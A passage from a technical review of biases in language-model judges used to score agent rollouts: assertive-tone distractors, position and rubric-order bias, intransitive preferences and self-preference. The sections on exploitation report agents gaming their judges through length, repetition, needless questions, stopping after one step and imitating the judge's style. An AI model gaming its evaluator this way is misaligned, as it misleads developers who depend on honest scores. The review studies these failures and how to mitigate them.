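Tripathi and colleagues call a feature like assertiveness a distractor, because it's irrelevant to what the judge has been told to assess. They used four open models as judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. Each judge scored single responses from 1 to 7 and compared pairs in both orders, with ties allowed.

The 35% comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, with responses from six chatbots. For each pair, the researchers recorded which response the judge preferred, had a model rewrite the loser in one of the three styles, and asked the judge again. The rewrite had to keep every fact and error. For example, one response to a word problem wrongly says that 15 people boarded a bus (the answer is 38), and the assertive version calls this "indisputable". The three styles worked about equally well, and the large judges were no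 harder to sway than the small ones.

The other dataset contains 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, so code can check how many rules a response follows. The judge was instructed to assess only the formatting. When both responses followed every rule and differed only in style, isolated scores tied on 85% to 93% of pairs, while pairwise verdicts tied on only 2% to 7%. In another test, one response broke some rules but sounded assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when that response broke only one or two rules, while isolated scoring stayed about as accurate.

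Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could climb a leaderboard this way. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots, made the responses of the bottom three more assertive, and ranked all six again. Under pairwise judging, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably. The isolated ranking changed less, but it doesn't seem to have been very accurate to begin with. Its original bottom three apparently included GPT-4, which would put GPT-4 below the much weaker Alpaca-13B.

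### Why style decides close comparisons

Suppose outage rollouts B and C both deserve 6.2 out of 7, and C's assertive tone adds 0.1 to the judge's impression. An isolated judge that reports whole numbers gives both a 6, but a judge that has to choose the better one picks C. When two rollouts are equally good, a forced choice is decided by whatever else differs between them, even if it barely influences the judge.

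Now suppose C really is better by 0.1. The isolated judge still gives both a 6, and the pairwise judge picks C again, this time correctly. Pairwise comparison brings out small differences that a coarse scale hides, whether or not those differences matter.

This can help a lot when the differences are real, as in Landesberg's test of chatbot responses. GPT-5's isolated scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, and its direct comparisons tied on only 3.9%. The comparisons were 80.6% accurate overall. Even if GPT-5 got every other pair right, it must have chosen correctly on at least about 68% of the pairs that its scores had tied.

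*The Coin Flip Judge* gives a less favorable example. Two small OpenAI models picked winners between responses with nearly equal average scores, and when they repeated a comparison, they gave a different verdict from their usual one 13.6% of the time. But both sets of responses averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the scores may have been too close to the maximum to show a real difference.

Tripathi and colleagues describe the isolated scores in their distractor study as probability-weighted averages. Such averages would almost never be exactly equal, so the reported tie rates probably come from rounded scores. If so, some of the protection against distractors came from rounding, and a developer who uses unrounded averages to break ties might bring back some of the influence of style.

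### Do newer judges have the same weakness?

The distractor study used short text responses, judges from 2024, and verdicts without written reasoning. It also had no neutral rewrite as a control, so some preferences might have flipped after any rewording. This is especially possible because a strong model rewrote the responses of much weaker ones and may have improved their prose. On open-ended questions, preferring better prose isn't clearly a mistake. The formatting test is more convincing because the judge was instructed to ignore style.

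Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 judges or with agent traces. Related tests suggest that stronger judges are less vulnerable. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested judges on 319 pairs of responses in which the worse one looks better but doesn't follow the instruction. Isolated scoring beat direct comparison by 16 points with GPT-3.5, but by only 2 points with GPT-4o. On ordinary chatbot responses, comparison was more accurate with every judge they tested using both methods.

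*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges for a preference for longer text. The bias was strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones. The paper also proves that a developer can't detect such a bias just by collecting more comparisons. If item $i$ has quality $\theta_i$ and length $x_i$, and $c$ is the judge's taste for length, comparisons reveal only the total

$$\theta_i + c\,x_i.$$

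Long reports may keep winning because they are better or because the judge favors length, and the comparisons fit both explanations equally well. Showing the judge the same content at two lengths would distinguish the explanations, because both versions would have the same $\theta$ by design. Tripathi and colleagues use rewrites to do the same for style.

The closest example from real agents is Behavior Judge, which sometimes preferred a computer-use run because redundant work had made its summary longer. It still chose better than the isolated judge that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested, though that judge had less help. The isolated judge did slightly better with about four runs to choose from, but its performance fell again at around ten.

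### When a third rollout changes the order of two

A judge shows choice-set sensitivity when its preference between two candidates depends on which others are present. For example, a group judge that reads B, C and the lucky guess A might rank B above C because both found the evidence but C wasted several steps. If D, which went straight to the right log, replaces A, B's detour to the wrong server stands out by comparison, and the judge might rank C above B, although neither has changed.

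Such a reversal isn't always an error, since D may show the judge how easy the right server was to find. But training might then reinforce B over C in one group and C over B in another.

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether changing a third response alters how a judge orders the other two. Two older Llama 3 judges ranked responses A, B and C, then A, B and D. When C or D was shown last, A and B swapped order in 7.1% of cases with the large judge and 10.5% with the small one. When C or D was shown first, the rates rose to 13.5% and 17.0%. A candidate may affect the judge more when it is shown before the other two. Some swaps could also be noise, because the published rates have no baseline for how often A and B swap when the same ranking is repeated.

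*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) does measure that noise, though for a model that sorts messages into categories rather than one that judges quality. Adding an unrelated category to a set of banking topics changed the model's top choice on 5% to 6% of messages, and adding a near-copy of an existing category changed it on 15%. On messages where the choice was already close, the rates were 14% to 16% and 31%, respectively. However, adding an off-topic category shifted the odds between two others only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as repeating the same call did. A test on agent traces would therefore need to rank the original group of candidates more than once, as well as rank a changed group.

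Near-copies are also a problem when a judge names a single winner. If a judge picks B over C half the time and someone adds a near-duplicate of C, the two versions of C may split C's wins while B keeps its own. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested for this pattern with four judges and responses from closely related chatbots. The effect appeared in the pooled results but shrank when the analysis compared results within each prompt, and only two judges still showed it. Part of the pooled effect probably arose because related chatbots do well and badly on the same prompts. Rollouts from a single agent are often more alike than responses from two related chatbots, so the problem could be larger when judges compare rollouts.

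### Preferences that run in a circle

Pairwise judges can also contradict themselves. Suppose the judge makes these choices:

- B over C, because C repeats its disk check.
- C over D, because D's verifier doesn't check anything.
- D over B, because B first went to the wrong server.

Each choice is reasonable, but no ranking of the three rollouts fits all three choices. This is called intransitivity, and it can arise when different criteria decide different matches. In a knockout between these rollouts, the one that sits out the first match wins.

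Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend an old statistical measure of this problem. If every rollout plays every other and rollout $i$ wins $w_i$ of its $n-1$ matches, the number of circular triples is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}.$$

In the outage, B, C and D all beat A and beat one another in a circle, so each has two wins and A has none. That gives $T = 4 - 3 = 1$. The maximum for four rollouts is 2, so the coefficient of consistency, $1 - T/T_{\max}$, is 0.5. A perfectly consistent judge scores 1, even if it always prefers the more assertive report. Pokharel and colleagues also found that the most consistent judge within a run wasn't the one whose rankings changed least between runs.

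Tripathi and colleagues found cycles in 7.6% of cases with their large Llama 3 judge and 10.8% with the small one. Coin flips would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. Newer judges don't always produce fewer cycles. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Earlier studies reviewed by Pokharel and colleagues found more cycles among candidates of similar quality. This is a problem for training because an agent's attempts become more alike as it learns.

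Repeating each match may not be enough to remove the cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) controlled for random variation, presentation order and prompt wording, and still found significant violations of transitivity in every model and dataset. It studied general preferences, including moral choices, so the rates of violation could be quite different when models judge rollouts.

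Asking for a complete ranking rules out cycles and may also be more accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o list MT-Bench responses from best to worst, and the list ordered 86.8% of pairs correctly. When GPT-4o first wrote out a verdict on every pair in the same prompt, 80.8% of those verdicts were correct.

### Labels that spread through a shared prompt

Other candidates can also pull judgments together. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train a model to find the first wrong step in a written math solution without using human labels. They put about 13 solutions in one prompt, attach a proposed label of correct or incorrect to each step, and measure how likely a language model considers those labels:

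$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_t \log p_{n,t}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of solutions, and $p_{n,t}$ is the probability of the proposed label for step $t$ of solution $n$, given everything before it in the prompt. The sum stops at the first step labeled incorrect.

However, "everything before it" includes the labels on earlier solutions. If those labels are all "no errors", the model considers "no errors" likely for the next solution too. Gadetsky and colleagues found that the score could be very high when every solution had the same label, either "no errors" or an error in the first step, regardless of where the real errors were. To prevent this, they add a penalty when more than about three-quarters of the batch, weighted by solution length, has one of these two labels.

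With the correction, the trained model scored 9 to 13 F1 points higher across four math datasets than the same language model judging solutions individually. The trained model reads one solution at a time, so joint scoring helped train it but wasn't needed afterward.

RULER's judge also writes its scores one after another, so an early score could influence later ones in a similar way. The judge might then be less likely to detect a rollout with no evidence in an otherwise good group. But Gadetsky and colleagues supplied the labels themselves and used solutions to different problems, so their result doesn't show how often a group judge would make this mistake.

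### Three remedies

Allowing ties is the simplest remedy, but judges rarely use the option. Tripathi and colleagues' judges almost never declared a tie when they could, and the same was true of Yu's stronger judge when it ranked lunar-lander flights. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, offering a tie also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's pairwise accuracy, from 74.2% to 73.2% on one dataset and from 80.0% to 78.1% on the other. However, every pair in those tests had a preferred response, so a tie was never the right answer.

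*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) proposes testing judges on pairs with known gaps in quality. A tie is correct when two responses differ only in presentation, such as added citation marks, but wrong when one response is moderately better. A developer could test both cases by pairing rollout B with an assertively worded copy, then with a copy that lacks the verifier's check.

Another remedy is to have the judge analyze each candidate separately before it compares them. Jeong and colleagues tried this on their misleading pairs:

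| Judge | Isolated scoring | Direct comparison | Separate analysis, then comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |

Separate analysis recovered most or all of the loss for the three weaker judges but barely helped GPT-4o. On ordinary responses, the effect of separate analysis ranged from a 3-point loss to a 1-point gain. These judges are now old, and a current one may gain even less.

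The judge has to analyze each response without seeing the other. When GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation for each response with both in view, it reached only 37.6%. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts and found that in 64 of them the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the response it then chose, so noticing flaws wasn't the main difficulty.

For agents, the extra computation is modest because the judge can reuse each analysis. Eight rollouts need only eight analyses, however many comparisons follow. Another benchmark called AgentLens, by Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), gives its side-by-side judge a separate review of each coding run, but the effect on accuracy is unknown.

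A developer can also rank only the runs that pass a correctness check, as *Prioritizing the Best* does. In the formatting test, the program that counts broken rules would remove every assertive output that broke a rule before the judge saw it. Filtering might help most on hard tasks. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a judge ranked groups of candidate solutions. On questions that models rarely answered correctly, it ranked wrong solutions above correct ones more often than not. Its rankings were still worse on these questions when the ratio of correct to wrong candidates was the same for all questions, so the difficulty of the questions probably contributed.

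A correctness check can't stop style from deciding among the runs that pass, such as B and an assertively worded copy of B.

### What an agent could learn to exploit

Because GRPO magnifies small differences, even a judge's slight bias toward assertive reports can shape what an agent learns. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a trick only if the agent tries it and the judge rewards it. Before training, only 19 of its model's 174,760 responses used any of 14 kinds of trick. But on a hard problem, a response that uses a trick to fool the judge may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. Agents can find assertive wording and extra length much more easily, because ordinary responses already vary in both.

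Some evidence suggests that agents learn such habits. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards. This seems to conflict with the finding that frontier judges have no length bias. Training may have amplified a preference too small for the earlier test to detect, or the rule-based rewards may have favored shorter outputs.

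In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a judge with 3 billion parameters learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier turns word for word and ask needless questions. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't the judge used in training.

Agents can also learn to do too little. Gadetsky and colleagues used their step-checking model to train another model to solve math problems. After about 100 rounds, that model was writing one sensible step and stopping, since a one-step solution has few chances to contain an error. With a step-checker trained on human labels, the same model was writing empty or nonsensical responses after about 30 rounds.

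These cases show that agents exploit judges, but not that they exploit side-by-side judges more. RULER's launch tests had no control group of agents trained on isolated scores from the same judge and rubric, which would help settle this. If comparison makes exploitation worse, outage verifiers trained on group scores should approve more confidently than those trained on isolated scores, without checking more logs.

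## Presentation order and preference for a judge's own model family

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor whichever candidate appears in a particular place in the prompt, such as first or last. Like an assertive tone, a rollout's position can change the verdict, but unlike tone, it isn't part of the rollout that the judge is scoring.

The usual test for order effects is an order swap. A developer asks the judge to compare outage rollouts B and C with B first, then again with C first. If the judge chooses B both times, its preference doesn't depend on the order. If it chooses the first rollout both times, it has picked B once and C once, so the two verdicts give no reason to prefer either rollout.

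### Separating preference from position

Suppose the judge chooses B with probability 0.9 when B comes first and 0.4 when B comes second. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show how to split these numbers into a real preference and a position bias. Let $q$ be the judge's preference for B and $b$ the bonus it gives to the first place, both measured in log-odds. Then

$$\ell_{\text{B first}} = q + b, \qquad \ell_{\text{B second}} = q - b.$$

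The average of the two log-odds is $q$, and half their difference is $b$. Here the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, so $q$ is 0.90 and $b$ is 1.30. Without the position bias, the judge would choose B about 71% of the time. With only the first order, the developer would know that $q+b$ is 2.20, but not how much of that comes from the judge's preference for B and how much from B being shown first. The method assumes that $b$ is the same for every pair, which may not be true of real judges.

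Verdicts can also change by chance. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested this in *Will the Judge Flip?* with four small open models and 100 pairs of responses. Repeating a comparison in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge. The models always chose the most likely next token, so repeated runs could vary little by chance.

However, swapping the order of two trajectories also changes the prompt, and any small edit might change a close verdict. To show that a judge prefers a particular position, one has to count which position wins when the verdicts before and after the swap conflict.

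### How often the order decides

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test that measures a judge's consistency without using human labels. In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs of answers, swapping the order gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. All three models are small or cheap, so these rates are weak evidence about strong judges.

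The main test covered thirteen judges and two sets of answers. In the easy set, six models of very different strength answered each question, and the judges were inconsistent on 7% to 28% of pairs. In the hard set, one model wrote all six answers, and the range rose to 25% to 57%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 7% to 25%, and GPT-5 Chat's from 14% to 44%. The hard set is more like a group of rollouts from one agent, so its rates are probably the better guide for training. These rates reflect more than position bias, because the judges sampled their answers with some randomness and the measure also counts a tie in one order and a win in the other as inconsistent.

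Feng and colleagues also report a rate of 33% for people on the hard set. But they gave the two orders to different people, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between annotators and doesn't measure the effect of order alone.

Some rates were even higher for longer texts. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, showed judges pairs of creative writing texts and pairs of medical systematic reviews, each in both orders. The creative writing texts average about 3,500 tokens and the reviews about 4,800. The judges had no rubric or reference text. The table shows how often each judge chose the same position in both orders, and how often it agreed with the human preference on creative writing.

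| Judge | Inconsistent, creative writing | Accuracy, creative writing | Inconsistent, systematic reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 52.7% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 58.8% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21.3% | 63.9% | 37.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 59.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 16.0% | 61.6% | 21.1% |
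| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 23.3% |

A judge that guessed at random would choose the same position both times on half of the pairs. GPT-4o mini did so on 78.7% of pairs, which is too often for random guessing, so it must have been favoring a position. A judge that ignored the texts and chose one position 88% of the time would reach about the same rate. GPT-5.2's rates are near 50%, so they could come from guessing, position bias on some pairs, or both.

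Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge on creative writing but agreed with the human preference only 55.9% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far less consistent but slightly more accurate. If neither judge declared ties, each inconsistent pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it counts as half correct. DeepSeek must then have been right on about 72% of its consistent pairs, and Kimi on only 57%.

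The most lopsided result comes from *BayesJudge*, which used 1,000 pairs of short news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the presentation order for 908 pairs. It chose the second summary both times for 794 of them and the first summary both times for only one. The other 113 followed no clear pattern. GPT-4o mini also favored the second summary, in 273 of its 329 order-dependent cases.

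Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the live judge in Koenigstein's AgensFlow. We can't infer from the summary result how biased it was on agent trajectories, because a judge's sensitivity to order can vary widely between tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts depended on the order in only 142 cases in *BayesJudge*, compared with 62% of pairs in the creative-writing test. The direction of the bias can also change, and *The Coin Flip Judge* reports that GPT-4o mini favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. Still, the Haiku result is a good reason to check whether AgensFlow's judge gave higher scores to the trajectories it read last.

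### An order swap on real coding runs

In the AgentLens benchmark for interactive coding agents, Podivilov and colleagues ran this kind of check on complete trajectories. For each pair of runs, their judge scores the second agent's advantage over the first on one axis at a time. Let $s(A,B)$ be the average of these scores when agent A comes first. They then calculate

$$\text{effect} = \frac{s(A,B)-s(B,A)}{2}, \qquad \text{residual} = \frac{s(A,B)+s(B,A)}{2}.$$

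The effect is the difference between the agents that remains after the swap. The residual is any average advantage that comes from being second.

In comparisons of Claude Opus 4.7 with the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the effects favored Opus by between 0.37 and 0.51 on the five axes, and no residual was larger than 0.03. In comparisons of GLM-5.1 with itself, the residuals were at most 0.04. These small residuals are reassuring because a judge that nearly always preferred the second candidate would have produced large ones.

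But the residuals are averages, so they would be about zero even if the order changed many verdicts, as long as half of the changes favored the first position and half favored the second. The AgentLens figures are therefore not comparable to the inconsistency rates above, and some individual verdicts may still have depended on the order.

The judge also had the separate reviews of each run and was prompted to base its decision mainly on them. Podivilov and colleagues believe this reduces position bias. That seems plausible, since the judge has less left to decide when it compares the two traces, but the researchers didn't run the same test without the reviews.

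### Isolated scoring has an order too

A judge that reads one rollout at a time can't favor the one shown first, but it still reads its rubric in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models score one text at a time using a rubric that described each score from 1 to 5. They listed the five descriptions in ten orders, so that each description appeared equally often in each position. A judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time.

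On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often, at 27.8% compared with 16.8% for the last. GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time.

When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, a criterion's position in the list also affected its scores significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The average gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions was 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and the texts, and the largest gap was 0.8. In the outage rubric, a rollout's recovery score might therefore depend on whether recovery is listed before or after correctness.

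Xu and colleagues then ranked four responses to each prompt twice, first by scores from the normal 1-to-5 order and then by averages over the ten orders. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. This probably overstates the effect of order. With one fixed order, the judge gives mostly whole-number scores, so several responses can tie for first place, and some of the changes would come from averaging breaking those ties rather than reversing a ranking.

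Part of this bias is harmless within a group of rollouts. If the rubric's order adds 0.2 to every rollout's recovery score, GRPO removes the 0.2 when it subtracts the group mean. But the bias can change the ranking if it affects only the rollouts that the judge is unsure about. A group judge that scores several axes is subject to bias from both the order of the rollouts and the order of the axes, because its prompt has to list both in some order.

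Some benchmarks already guard against the effects of rubric order. In *MCP-Bench*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) test agents on tasks that involve 250 tools. Their judge scores each run alone on axes that include grounding, awareness of dependencies between tools, and efficiency. They shuffle the axes and their subdivisions five times for every run and average the five sets of scores. Testing 20 models on 104 tasks therefore takes 10,400 judge calls instead of 2,080. They report that the procedure makes scores less variable, though averaging five calls would reduce random noise even without shuffling.

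Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that shuffling the order matters. Averaging a judge's scores over ten different orders improved its agreement with human scores. Three orders achieved 70% of that improvement and five achieved 87%, while ten repetitions of a single order achieved only 8%. The judges ran without sampling randomness, so repeating an order produced little variation to average out. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias, but showing it worked examples for the two ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

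### The cost of canceling order effects

For a pair of rollouts, a developer can correct for order bias by having the judge compare them in both orders, as ArenaRL does, which doubles the number of judge calls. If the judge picks a winner instead of giving scores, the developer can count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This discards little useful information, at least with small judges. In tests by Shaik and colleagues, the verdict from the first order was right for only 47% to 51% of the pairs where swapping the order changed the verdict, compared with 60% to 69% of the pairs where it didn't.

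To avoid a second call with the order swapped, Shaik and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from the judge's internal activations whether the swap would change its verdict. Given one random pair where the swap changed the verdict and one where it didn't, the classifier assigned the first a higher risk 62% to 85% of the time. A developer could then make the second call only for the risky pairs. They haven't measured how much this would save, and the method can't be used with closed judges because it needs access to the model's internals.

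Order is much harder to balance in groups, since eight rollouts have $8! = 40{,}320$ possible orders, too many to try them all. Eight rotations put every rollout in every place once, so if each place adds a fixed amount to the score, that amount cancels. But rotations leave most neighbors unchanged. If C looks bad because it comes straight after B, it will still come straight after B in seven of the eight prompts. Adding the same rotations in reverse helps, for a total of sixteen prompts.

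Averaging over a few random orders is a reasonable compromise. If a trace's position in the prompt contributes an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging over $K$ random orders reduces it to about $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. For a hypothetical $\sigma$ of 0.04, four orders reduce the error to about 0.02, but the judge has to read every trace four times.

In training, developers can get much of the benefit without extra judge calls by shuffling each group once. Shuffling doesn't make any single score more accurate, but it turns a consistent bias into noise, which did little harm in Yu's lunar-lander test. The bias is dangerous when the order is related to some property of the rollouts, such as their length. If the training code lists rollouts in the order they finish, short runs tend to come first. A judge that favors the last position will then repeatedly reward long runs, which could teach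 the agent to take unnecessary steps.

### When self-preference cancels and when it doesn't

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor output from its own model or model family. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided influential early evidence of it. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own writing, self-preference grew as recognition improved.

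These models are now old, and summaries have no correct answer, so it's hard to say how much of such a preference is unjustified. A strong model may favor its own output because the output is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified from unjustified preference. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when their own answers were wrong, judges still tended to favor them, and stronger models did so more. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced this tendency.

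Whether self-preference matters for agents depends on what the judge is comparing. Suppose the judge's score for rollout $i$ is

$$r_i = q_i + f_i + c\,x_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the rollout's quality, $f_i$ is a fixed bonus if the agent belongs to the judge's family, $x_i$ is how closely the rollout resembles the judge's own style, and $c$ is how much the judge likes that style. The difference between two scores is

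$$r_i-r_j = (q_i-q_j)+(f_i-f_j)+c\,(x_i-x_j).$$

If one agent produced both rollouts, $f_i$ and $f_j$ are equal and the bonus cancels out, so a fixed bonus from a judge in the agent's own family doesn't affect any advantage in GRPO. The bonus remains when different agents produced the rollouts. For example, two outage teams that both deserve 0.80 would score 0.83 and 0.80 if the judge added 0.03 for the team from its own family.

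The same reasoning applies to ArenaRL, where Qwen3-Max judged a Qwen agent in both training and evaluation. A fixed bonus for Qwen models could have inflated the agent's win rate against other companies' models, but it can't easily explain why ArenaRL beat GRPO, because both started from the same Qwen model.

The style term doesn't cancel, even among rollouts from one agent. One explanation of self-preference, which Xu and colleagues attribute to Wataoka and colleagues (2024), is that judges favor text they can predict easily, which usually includes their own. If so, the bonus varies between rollouts. If B and C are equally good but B's messages sound more like the judge's writing, B gets the higher advantage. Over many groups, the agent learns to write like its judge, and the same judge will score that as progress in a later evaluation.

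### Exchanging the judges

AgentLens provides a rare test of self-preference on real agent trajectories. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge runs by two coding agents, one based on each model. The judges chose different winners in 23% of the 157 combinations of task and axis. Each judge preferred the agent from its own family in 18% of all combinations and the agent from the other family in 5%.

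| Axis | Each judge preferred its own family | Each judge preferred the other family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasantness | 11 | 0 |
| End result | 7 | 3 |
| Tool calls | 7 | 2 |
| Following instructions | 3 | 2 |
| Pitfalls | 1 | 0 |

If family made no difference, the two columns would be about equal. A split of 29 to 7 would be very unlikely by chance, although the five axes share the same runs and so aren't independent.

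Pleasantness, the most subjective axis, accounted for 11 of the 29 cases. The pitfalls axis, which covers unproductive loops, missing checks and stopping too early, had one disagreement of either kind. The tool-call axis, which includes recovery from tool errors, had seven cases of self-preference and two of the opposite. Judges may show less self-preference when asked specific questions about what happened in a run than when asked how pleasant the agent was, but these counts are too small to be sure.

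The exchange can't show which judge was biased, since one could have been neutral while the other caused every disagreement. It also can't show whether a judge favors its own family's runs because it recognizes them or because it prefers the way they are written. If OpenAI trains its models both to write in a certain way and to value that way of writing, GPT-5.5 will favor GPT-5.5's runs without recognizing them. Either way, a developer comparing two agents gets an unfair result.

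Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, and changing the judge shifted the average score by only about 4% of the scale. Self-preference therefore matters mainly when two systems have close scores. GPT-5.4 judges the AgentLens leaderboard, yet Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 there by 81.5 to 73.0 when both use the same agent framework. GPT-5.5 leads Sonnet 4.6 by only 2.8 points, which a modest preference for the judge's own model family might explain.

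### AgensFlow's three-judge audit

Koenigstein's audit of AgensFlow shows how much a small gain can depend on the judge. A warm start (routing that begins with experience from other tasks) raised quality by 0.052 under one judge but by only 0.012 under three judges.

The audit doesn't test whether this is self-preference. Judges can also disagree because they weigh grounding and coordination differently, have different position biases, or are noisy. AgensFlow also learns from its live judge's scores, so it may have learned what that judge scores highly, whichever models did the work.

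Self-preference is still possible, because AgensFlow chooses which model runs each step. A warm start could have raised the score by sending more work to the judge's own family. Testing this would require comparing how each judge scored runs by different model families, as Podivilov and colleagues did. The change in the overall gain shows only that the original estimate depended heavily on a single judge.

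### What a panel of judges can fix

Using several judges is a common response to both problems, but it costs more and may gain little. Feng and colleagues combined the verdicts of three strong judges and compared the panel with its best member. On the hard set, inconsistency after a swap was 24.5% for the panel and 25.0% for its best member. For a panel of weaker judges, the figures were 40.0% and 41.5%. The relative reductions were somewhat larger on the easy set, at 7% for the strong panel and 13% for the weak one.

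Letting copies of a model debate the verdict increased inconsistency in three of four tests. Having the judge write a rubric for each question and then use it for every comparison was cheaper and worked better than either panel, reducing inconsistency by about 16%.

A panel of judges can't remove a bias that its members share. Zhang, Meng and colleagues suggest that judges with different position biases cancel one another out, but all three of their judges favoured the trajectory shown second, by very different amounts. Averaging their verdicts would dilute Claude Haiku 4.5's strong bias without removing it. Judging each pair in both orders addresses the bias directly, and with three judges takes six calls per pair.

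Panels are more useful against self-preference. If three judges come from three families and each gives its own family a bonus of 0.03, the panel's average score for an agent from one of those families rises by 0.01 instead of 0.03. Two agents from different families on the panel gain the same amount, so the bonus doesn't affect the comparison between them. An agent from a fourth family is at a disadvantage of 0.01, so a developer comparing many systems may prefer judges whose families aren't competing.
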